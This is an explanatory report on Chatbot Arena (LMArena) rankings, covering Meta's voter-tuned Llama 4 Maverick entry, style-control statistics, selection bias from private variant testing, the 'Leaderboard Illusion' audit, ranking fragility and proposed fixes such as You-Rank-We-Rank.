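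The policy did not say how many versions of a model a provider could test, or whether the provider had to disclose the scores of versions it chose not to release. A later copy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, says that all providers may test "multiple variants" before release, subject to the system's constraints. The May 2024 version lacks that sentence, and the later copy also contains rules dated June and July 2025, so it is poor evidence of what LMSYS had told the public in 2024.

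Attentive visitors knew that companies were testing unreleased models on the site. In May 2024, an unidentified entry called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" turned out to be GPT-4o, and xAI, Meta and Google also tested models there before release. By April 2025 the site had run more than 300 such tests, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025).

### Voters, prompts and facts

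Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoyed trying new models. In the data up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. The prompts covered about 600 topics, none making up much more than 1% of the total. But they came from people chatting on a free website, and the founders warned that the prompts might not resemble specialist work or the requests businesses send to models. When Arena began to pick out expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% qualified, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

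Voters may also fail to notice when an answer is false. To test this, the founders gave Berkeley graduate students 160 random battles in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced a weaker model, either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes per battle checking facts with tools like search engines. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

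They considered this good evidence for the quality of the votes, but the test was too easy to show much. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82% to 89% of the battles. Excluding ties, someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the students more often than the real voters did.

Random mistakes by individual voters make the gaps between models look smaller, but they mostly cancel out and need not ruin the ranking. Both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b, the voters in 81% of battles and the students in 87% to 89%. Errors that many voters share are more serious. If most people can't spot a confident falsehood, or are swayed by an answer's length and formatting, more votes will only narrow the confidence interval around a misleading score.

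## April 2025: Llama 4 and the effect of answer style

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone could download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for what Meta called "an experimental chat version" of the model, which it had not released. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score put it in second place, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

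The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers soon complained that Maverick did worse elsewhere than on Chatbot Arena, even when they used Meta's recommended instructions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that online services were still setting the models up, and denied that Meta had trained them on test sets. Setup problems may explain some of the poor results in the first days, but not why Meta had entered a different model on Chatbot Arena. The Verge found that Meta's materials described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants".

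LMArena responded two days after the launch in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected providers to, and that Meta should have been more open about having tuned the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to suit people's preferences. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version, and said it would change its policies. It later required ranked models to match the released ones.

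LMArena bears some of the blame. The policy it inherited from LMSYS, at least as it stood in May 2024, barred unreleased models from the public leaderboard, so this version should not have been listed, no matter how clearly Meta had labelled it.

By 12 April the downloadable Maverick had its own rank, which The Decoder reported as 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that it ranked below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 30-place drop makes the released model look worse than it was, because many neighbouring models were only a few points apart.

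In remarks that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. Zuckerberg was explaining a poor rank, so he had an obvious reason to call the test easy to game, but the two ranks support his claim. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further, telling the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's summary, *'Results Were Fudged'*. This matches what happened on Chatbot Arena, and it is a different accusation from training on test questions.

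The model in second place was not the model Meta released. A developer who downloaded Maverick because of the score of 1417 got a model that voters liked much less. Critics reported weeks later that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch, and choosing the best of many noisy scores produces an overestimate. But the gap between the two Mavericks doesn't show how large that overestimate is. Meta had tuned only one of them for voters, so the gap could be almost entirely a real difference in what voters preferred.

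### What voters saw

In the published battles, the experimental Maverick consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than its opponents, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in other ways of testing models, gives an extreme example in which the tuned version was asked what time it was and replied with bold text, emojis and paragraphs of flattery.

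A Beebom reporter read through the battles for *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* and was baffled that voters kept choosing answers that were too long and often wrong. This is one reader's impression, not an error rate, but it fits the founders' own finding that voters sometimes overlooked factual mistakes. Reading the battles also can't show whether people voted for Maverick because of its style or for some other reason. LMSYS had been trying to separate the effect of style from other causes since the previous summer.

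### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction called style control. It estimates each model's strength as before, but adds four measured differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation: length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes:

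P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

β is a model's strength, and multiplying it by about 174 converts it to points on the Arena scale. Each z is the difference between the answers on one style feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The software estimates β and γ together from the votes. If every γ were zero, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

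For length, z starts as a proportion:

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. The software then rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation across battles. It treats headers, bold passages and lists the same way.

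The calculation can separate a model's wordiness from its quality because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are unusually long compared with their opponents', γ for length rises, and models that are always wordy get less credit for their wins. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding out what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

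LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, which gives an answer that is one standard deviation longer an advantage of about 43 points. An answer with one standard deviation more lists, headers or bold text gained only three to five points. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B, a lead of 70 points, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer but otherwise similar in format. Style control subtracts 43 points for length, leaving A with a lead of 27. A would then be expected to win 54% of battles between equally long answers.

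The correction moved some models a long way in the overall ranking, in which several models could share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS called length the dominant factor, yet Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the correction for formatting than from the correction for length. One reason is that the features overlap. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when LMSYS left length out of the calculation, some of its effect was attributed to lists, and their weight rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

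When The Decoder switched on style control in April 2025, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. Style control changes every model's score, and only the gaps within one ranking are meaningful, so the 110-point drop doesn't measure the effect of style. The released version ranked 32nd. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, style control should have moved the experimental one much further down. Either voters liked something about its style that the four style-control features don't capture, or they found its answers more helpful.

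LMArena tested the first possibility that same month. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the regression. They had a Google model rate the tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With tone included, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. The weight for emojis was almost zero, so Maverick probably gained more from its enthusiastic tone than from the emojis that readers had noticed.

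*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025. Before then, visitors had to select the corrected ranking themselves, so when Llama 4 launched, the headline ranking was still not adjusted for the advantage that longer, more formatted answers gained.

### Does the correction work?

Style control can adjust only for features its designers measure, and other arenas have found more features associated with winning. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a competing leaderboard, also measured loading time and found that users favoured the slower answer. Scale AI suspects that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor may explain the pattern. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA,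 an arena run by the French government, and found that voters favoured answers with a more varied vocabulary. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised the odds of winning by 17%, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The four features Arena controls for don't include vocabulary, so a provider could still gain votes by tuning for it.

The weights are also less stable than a single published set suggests. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, collected votes on the results, then let the agents improve their chatbots and collected votes again. They estimated the style weights afresh each time:

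| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The first round had only 795 usable votes and the second 1,096, so the swings in the weights for length and bold text may be mostly noise. The weight for lists is harder to dismiss, because even the low end of its margin of error was well above Chatbot Arena's figure in both rounds. An arena therefore needs to estimate the weights from its own votes and update them as its models and visitors change.

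A more serious objection, which LMSYS raised itself, is that the correction may remove real quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write an answer that is both longer and better, and the regression would attribute its win to length. One chatbot in Huang and colleagues' experiment began with a median answer of 61 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. After its agent had studied the votes, the median was 508 tokens, and its style-controlled score had risen by 172 points relative to a reference model made by NVIDIA. The correction for length may have been too small, but the longer answers may also have been better, since a few sentences leave out substance when a question needs a page.

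Formatting can be useful too. In the French data, answers with more bold text won more often when people asked for summaries or advice, where bold text can guide the eye. There was no clear benefit for translations, where it has little purpose. Code blocks were associated with winning on coding requests but not on ordinary writing. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with untested keyword rules, so these results are tentative, but they are consistent with voters partly rewarding layout that helped them. Tone may also be part of what users want. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, and suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

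If style control mainly removed bias, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven sets of benchmark results, and correcting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. The differences for formatting were all small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the raw ranking is better, but they also give no reason to assume that the corrected one is closer to ability.

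The comparison also left out the models most affected by the choice. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the style-controlled order more believable, but the capability index had no matching entry for either model.

These studies all use votes on answers that differed in both content and style. An experiment could separate the two by showing people the same content in different formats. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

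Even a perfect experiment would give only an average effect, and people disagree about style. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used Chatbot Arena's votes to estimate these differences and found that people differ mainly over features such as readability, length, tone and formatting. A single weight for length applies the same correction for someone who wants a full explanation and someone who wants one line. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky made a similar complaint, that no single ranking can serve every user. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side, so that readers can at least see which models' positions depend on whether the correction is applied.

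## April–May 2025: the dispute over private testing and selective disclosure

Just over three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Shivalika Singh and twelve co-authors published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Chatbot Arena. They accused the site of letting a few large companies privately test many variants of a model, release the one voters liked best and hide the other scores.

The lead authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose own models compete on Chatbot Arena. Their co-authors came from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions. The paper discloses Cohere's involvement and explains how the audit began. In October 2024 Cohere entered an open-weight model called Aya Expanse, which seemed to appear in very few battles. Cohere's researchers asked the organisers about this in November and learned that some providers were testing several variants at once. The Decoder noted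 that Cohere may be among the companies disadvantaged by the site's practices. That is a good reason to check the paper's claims, and many of the claims about private testing can be checked with arithmetic alone.

### Asking the models who made them

The audit drew on records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. LMArena had apparently removed private models from the data it released, however, so these records could not show who was testing what. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a script that visited the site from January to March 2025 and took part in about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. In a typical battle, the script did the following:

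1. It asked both models "Who are you?", sometimes adding a request to name whoever had trained them.
2. It asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, so that both models would probably give the same answer.
3. It voted for a tie and recorded the answers and the models' names. For a private model, the name was a code name such as "kronus" or "goblin".

The site discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected anyone's score.

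Singh and colleagues attributed 64 private models to ten providers and could not identify another 14. On the main leaderboard they counted 27 from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Another 16 Meta models appeared only on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Models' responses about who made them are imperfect evidence of their origin. Responses from "Kronus" named Meta 73 times, but those from seven entries called "unicorn-engine" named it only 18 times in total, including just once each for two of the entries. Without these seven, Meta's total would be 20 rather than 27. Responses from several other entries named ChatGPT or a Google model, but the entries belonged to an LMArena research project, so Singh and colleagues reassigned them. Anyone can download and retrain Meta's Llama models, so responses from another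 company's model might also name Llama. The 27 code names may not represent 27 different models, since a provider can enter the same model twice, as Cohere itself did.

The count could therefore be off by several but is unlikely to be far wrong. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed many of the paper's claims, but not the totals for Meta or Google. It also counted nine private tests by Cohere itself, over a longer period than the audit, which had found six. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, no longer names Meta but still reports that one provider tested 27 variants.

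The evidence for earlier private testing on this scale is weaker. Singh and colleagues note that Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it a day later with another model. They argue that Google was probably testing several models at once, because no company could develop a new one so quickly. That may be true, but two successive releases are weak evidence of how many variants Google had tried.

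### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A model's measured score is its true score, the one it would get from unlimited votes, plus an error that depends on which battles happened to take place. Suppose a model fights n battles against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known. With 3,000 battles, the standard error of its win rate, which is the typical size of the error, is 0.5 ÷ √3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point of wins is worth about seven points on the Arena scale, so the standard error of the score is about 6.3 points:

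standard error = 347 ÷ √n

The error in a single score is as likely to be positive as negative, so it isn't biased. Now suppose that a provider enters two identical copies and reports only the higher score. That score is too low only if both copies were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The other three-quarters of the time, the provider reports a score that is too high. This is selection bias, and its average size for N identical variants is:

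bias = standard error × c(N)

Here c(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Identical variants tested | c(N) | Bias with 3,000 battles each | Bias with 2,000 battles each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 17.5 |

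The first few variants add the most points. Going from one variant to ten adds almost ten points, but going from ten to fifty adds less than five.

Singh and colleagues prove that some bias is unavoidable whenever the scores are noisy. Their proof uses the same reasoning as Dodge and colleagues' 2019 formula for a researcher's expected best result.

The two sides' estimates of this effect were fairly close. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but they approximated c(N) as √(2 ln N), which is too high for 50 variants. LMArena simulated the effect using real Chatbot Arena data and found about 11 points. Its figure may be lower because many real votes are ties. A tie counts as half a win, so scores that include ties vary less than scores based only on wins and losses. If a third of votes were ties, the 14.3 points in the table would fall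 to about 12.

### Where the hundred points came from

Singh and colleagues reported that testing just ten variants could raise a provider's best score by about 100 points. This much larger figure caused the most argument. In their simulation, the researchers drew different true scores for the variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, then recorded the highest.

LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depended entirely on the spread of scores the researchers had chosen. The objection is sound. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The second version of the paper repeats the 100-point gain in its main text, but its appendix reports that the same simulation showed a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation of only about 27. The two descriptions cannot both be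 right, and Singh and colleagues did not take either spread from data on real variants.

LMArena's note also complained that the simulation confused luck with real differences between variants. An example from the paper's appendix shows how much this matters. Suppose that a provider tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate a "bias" of about 56 points. With the exact value of c(50), the best measured score is about 47 points above the average variant. Luck's share of this is the same as its share of the total variance:

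6.3² ÷ (6.3² + 20²) = 9%

So about 4 of the 47 points are luck, and the other 43 are a real advantage with Chatbot Arena's voters. The winner's score is inflated less than it would be if all 50 variants were identical, because the variant that scores highest is usually the one voters prefer most.

Someone who uses the released model gets what voters preferred, so it is misleading to call the 43 points bias. The 43 points could still be unfair to other providers. In another of the paper's simulations, a company whose variants are weaker on average beats a stronger rival because it can test several and the rival enters only one. The ranking of the two released models may be accurate, but it is poor evidence that the winning company has better methods. Researchers had made a similar complaint in 2019 about papers that compared a heavily tuned model with a lightly tuned one.

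### Cohere's live tests

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the paper had left out the margins of error. LMArena gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± about 20, so the intervals overlap heavily. With margins this wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a third of the time, so the result was ordinary noise, as LMArena said.

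But Singh and colleagues had entered identical models to find out how much scores could differ through noise alone. With these margins, a provider that tested two copies and published only the higher score would overstate its model's score by about seven points on average. Judging by the margins, each copy also probably had only about 600 to 1,200 votes, well below the 3,000 that both sides assumed in their calculations.

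The other test used two different variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Both had been among Cohere's final candidates, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the margins of error were similar to those for the smaller model, a 38-point gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the first variant. This is a realistic example of how private testing helps a provider, because the public's votes separated two variants that Cohere's internal tests had not clearly distinguished. But this is only one pair, and Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of what they observed, so the usual benefit may be smaller.

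### Was private testing open to everyone?

LMArena denied that it favoured large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, if the site had capacity, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

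This comparison omits Meta and Google, the two companies with the highest counts in the audit. Cohere is also an unusual case. Its staff had learned about private testing by questioning the organisers, and they say Cohere had never tested privately on Chatbot Arena before the experiments for this paper. The nine tests show that a company that knew about private testing could get it, but not that everyone knew. The absence of academic laboratories from the audit doesn't establish whether they knew, because a small laboratory may not have had several variants to test.

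LMArena also rejected the paper's claim that it had an "unstated policy", since LMSYS had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Those rules made the existence of private testing public, but gave readers no reason to expect 27 variants from one company. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants.

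The site had first responded on social media that it published only the score of the model that a provider released, so a provider could not report the highest score from its tests. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this response disappointing. The rule is meant to stop a company from advertising one variant's score and releasing another, as Meta had done with Maverick, but it does not stop a company from testing dozens of variants and releasing whichever scored highest.

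### What fresh votes can and cannot fix

LMArena's best statistical argument was that selection bias fades as voting continues after a model's release. The provider did not use the new votes to choose the model, so they are not biased in its favour. If the site combines them with the old votes, the bias shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. If a company picks the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants after 2,000 votes each, that variant's score is about 15.5 points too high at first, 7.8 after another 2,000 votes, and 1.6 once the total reaches 20,000.

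The bias is largest at launch, however, when companies announce their scores and journalists report them. LMArena acknowledged that it had been announcing the scores of privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A launch score could therefore be based entirely on the votes the provider had used to choose the variant. LMArena planned to label such a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. If a provider tested exactly ten identical variants, the launch score would have an average bias of 12 points and no label.

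A simpler remedy is to discard the private votes and calculate the public score only from new ones. This removes the bias immediately but widens the margin of error in the first days.

If a variant won its private tests because visitors enjoyed its flattering tone, new visitors will probably enjoy it too, and fresh votes will not lower its score. LMArena considered this good because, in its view, a benchmark should help providers find their best models. Private votes then serve as a development set, and the practice is statistically sound if the final score comes from fresh votes.

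Whether the chosen variant is also better for other purposes depends on how closely the voters' preferences match the needs of the model's eventual users. Private testing makes this old question of construct validity more pressing, because a company with 27 variants can search much more thoroughly than a company with one for whatever appeals to Chatbot Arena's visitors, whether that is a charming style or a correct answer.

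### The missing scores

Willison wanted the leaderboard to state how many variants a provider had tested before choosing the one in first place, and what the others had scored. This information would have helped readers judge the company's whole family of models and settled much of the argument between LMArena and its critics. If 27 variants with 3,000 votes each had scores with a standard deviation of about six points, luck could account for nearly all the differences among them, but if it was 20 points or more, most of the winner's lead was real. LMArena had collected the votes needed to calculate this for Meta's variants, but did not report their scores in its reply.

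Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score, with no option to withdraw it, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time for each provider. By the calculation above, a limit of three identical variants would reduce the bias with 3,000 votes to about five points. A company could still test many variants one after another, so the limit would work properly only alongside full disclosure.

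They accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting the public try models in development while a company keeps its plans secret until launch. Publishing the scores after launch would preserve most of that secrecy. LMArena's initial plans included neither the limit nor the disclosure.

### How little separates the leading models

An error of 11 or 14 points matters, even on a scale where scores exceed 1,000, because the top models' scores are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the time it was written, the first-place model beat the twentieth-place model only 58% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(58 ÷ 42), or about 56 points. That averages three points per place over 19 places, so even LMArena's estimate of 11 points for the best of 50 variants would raise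 a model about four places.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every possible combination of votes would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. For two closely ranked models, estimate how much each vote in the dataset contributes to the gap between their scores.
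2. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
3. Recalculate all the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

The last step uses the full calculation, so the reversals they report are certain, although the shortcut may miss others.

In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough. The two votes recorded surprising defeats for one version of GPT-4, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place. Removing three votes changed which model was fifth. The table compares this with the votes or matches needed to change the leader in some other rankings:

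| Ranking | Removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (models that interpret images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web programming) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, with human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

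Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is harder to overturn because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also ranked only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been further apart in score. Huang and colleagues found that a ranking is easier to overturn when the scores are close.

Removing two votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena because two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, and the site still had to list one above the other. These were the two most damaging votes out of more than 57,000, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. The result also doesn't mean that two dishonest visitors could put any model they liked in first place. A reader who checks the confidence intervals would treat the two models as equals, but a company that wants to announce that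 it is number one benefits from even the smallest lead. Between models this close, even a one-point selection bias could decide which company can make that claim.

### Entering the same model more than once

Providers can also benefit from noise without private testing. Hays and colleagues studied a provider that openly enters several copies of one model, all listed on the leaderboard, and cares only about its highest-ranked copy. They assumed, in Arena's favour, that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the only problem is the limited number of votes.

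An extra copy of a model gives the provider another chance at a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues compare to a lottery ticket. It also adds a competitor, which slightly changes every model's estimated score and may help or hurt the provider. They proved that this second effect shrinks as votes and models accumulate. With enough of both, a provider gains from an extra copy whenever its model has a real chance of topping a ranking the provider cares about but is not certain to do so.

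In the simplest case, ten providers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one provider enters two copies of its model, it has two of the 11 entries and an 18% chance. With ten copies, it has ten of the 19 entries and a 53% chance, although its model is no better than anyone else's.

To estimate the effect in practice, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 and treated them as the models' true scores. They simulated votes, added one to five copies of a model, and recorded the best rank any copy reached. With one extra copy, some models rose seven places or more. The largest gains came in the rankings for coding, expert prompts and long conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average and many models had similar scores.

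The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. They mostly disappeared for the best models, which had few places left to climb. So duplicates are more useful for moving up a crowded specialist ranking than for taking first place overall. The results come from simulated votes, and Hays and colleagues did not look for evidence that any company had deliberately submitted large numbers of copies to Arena.

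### Making providers choose in advance

Platforms cannot easily ban duplicates. A company may refuse to let anyone inspect its model, and it could make a trivial change to each copy so that no two were strictly identical. Hays and colleagues therefore designed a ranking method that doesn't need to detect copies. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and it works as follows:

1. Each provider submits its models together with its own ranking of them, from best to worst.
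2. The platform collects votes and calculates Bradley–Terry scores as usual.
3. If a model scores higher than one that its provider ranked above it, the platform lowers its score to match. More precisely, each model gets the lowest score among itself and all the models that its provider ranked above it.
4. The platform ranks all providers' models by these corrected scores.

Suppose Cohere had entered its two identical Aya Vision models under this system and named one its favourite before they were scored. If the favourite scored 1069 and the other 1052, both scores would stand, and Cohere's best would be 1069. If the favourite scored 1052, the platform would lower the other's 1069 to 1052. Both outcomes are equally likely because the models are identical, so Cohere's best score would average 1060.5, the same as if it had entered only one copy.

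Hays and colleagues proved that the benefit of entering copies becomes negligible with enough votes and models. In their simulations, the benefit averaged close to zero, although a few models still gained about two places because the added copy changed other models' scores. The final rankings were also more accurate than those from Arena's usual method when providers ranked their own models correctly, because the providers' knowledge helped correct unlucky results. They usually remained more accurate when providers made mistakes, unless the mistakes were very large.

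However, a provider may have a reason to misreport its ranking. Suppose it has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead the ranking of open-weight models. If the provider truthfully puts the closed model first and that model scores low by chance, the platform will lower the open-weight model's score too. The provider might therefore put the open-weight model first to protect it. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each ranking, so that a closed model cannot affect the ranking of open-weight models. Another version corrects two scores only if their confidence intervals overlap, which prevents a provider's mistaken ranking from overriding clear evidence from voters.

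Another weakness is that the basic method assumes everyone enters at once, while real leaderboards accept new models all the time. A company could enter one copy, wait for its score, then enter another at the top of its list, and repeat this until a copy scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Their method lets platforms keep private testing. A company that is unsure which of its models is best could use private votes to rank them, and would gain nothing from lucky results as long as the platform calculated the public scores only from new votes.

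## 2024–2025: unequal sampling, data access and model removal

Cohere began questioning Chatbot Arena because its Aya Expanse model seemed to appear in very few battles. A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Every battle has two models, so the rates add up to 200%, and if 40 models took equal turns, each would appear in 5% of battles. Showing some models much more often than others may distort the scores. It also gives some companies more of the visitors' prompts, even if the scores are corrected.

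### Which models appeared most

For each provider, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the highest rate that any of its models reached on a single day between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues calculated these peaks from the battles their script had taken part in, using only days with at least 100. Some of the results were:

| Provider | Model | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
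| Google | enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 24 of 182 | 13.2% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

The tenfold gap between Google and Reka exaggerates the usual difference. Google had 18 models in this comparison and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances to have a day with an unusually high rate. Reka's model also appeared in only five battles, so its true rate could easily have been 1% or 7%.

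The models' ages explain part of the gap. Cohere's two public Aya Expanse models never exceeded about 4%, while its new private entries reached 7% to 11%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a proprietary model from early 2024, peaked at 1.7%, lower than Reka's peak. But age does not explain why four of Google's private entries exceeded 20% while none of Cohere's exceeded 11%.

LMArena said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) adds that visitors wanted early access to new models, and that extra battles helped new models' scores settle quickly.

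The founders' 2024 rule, which favours pairs where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty, has no term for a model's quality. Under it, the chance of drawing a pair is proportional to:

√(σ² ÷ n) − √(σ² ÷ (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and σ² is the estimated variance of its results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be sampled as one with 1,000.

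Under this rule, new models would appear more often because they have few votes, but strong models would do so only if their results were still uncertain. Singh and colleagues had seen no evidence that the site was using the rule and asked it to do so. LMArena's practice is defensible, since the site depends on unpaid voters, who may leave if they keep getting weak models. But this defence is about attracting visitors, and the models that appear less often get less precise scores. A model with a tenth of the battles has a margin of error about three times as wide.

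### Does unequal sampling bias the scores?

If the Bradley–Terry model describes voters correctly, sampling a model less often widens the margin of error on its score but does not bias the score. A 64% win rate means a lead of about 100 points whether two models meet 100 times or 10,000 times.

Unequal sampling can bias scores when the Bradley–Terry model does not fit the data. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles with B, and B wins 60% of its battles with C, but A and C split theirs evenly. No set of scores reproduces all three results, so the software finds the best fit. If each pair meets equally often, the best fit puts A about 47 points above C. If A and C meet ten times as often as the other pairs, their even split counts for more, and A's lead shrinks to about 7 points even though no win rate has changed.

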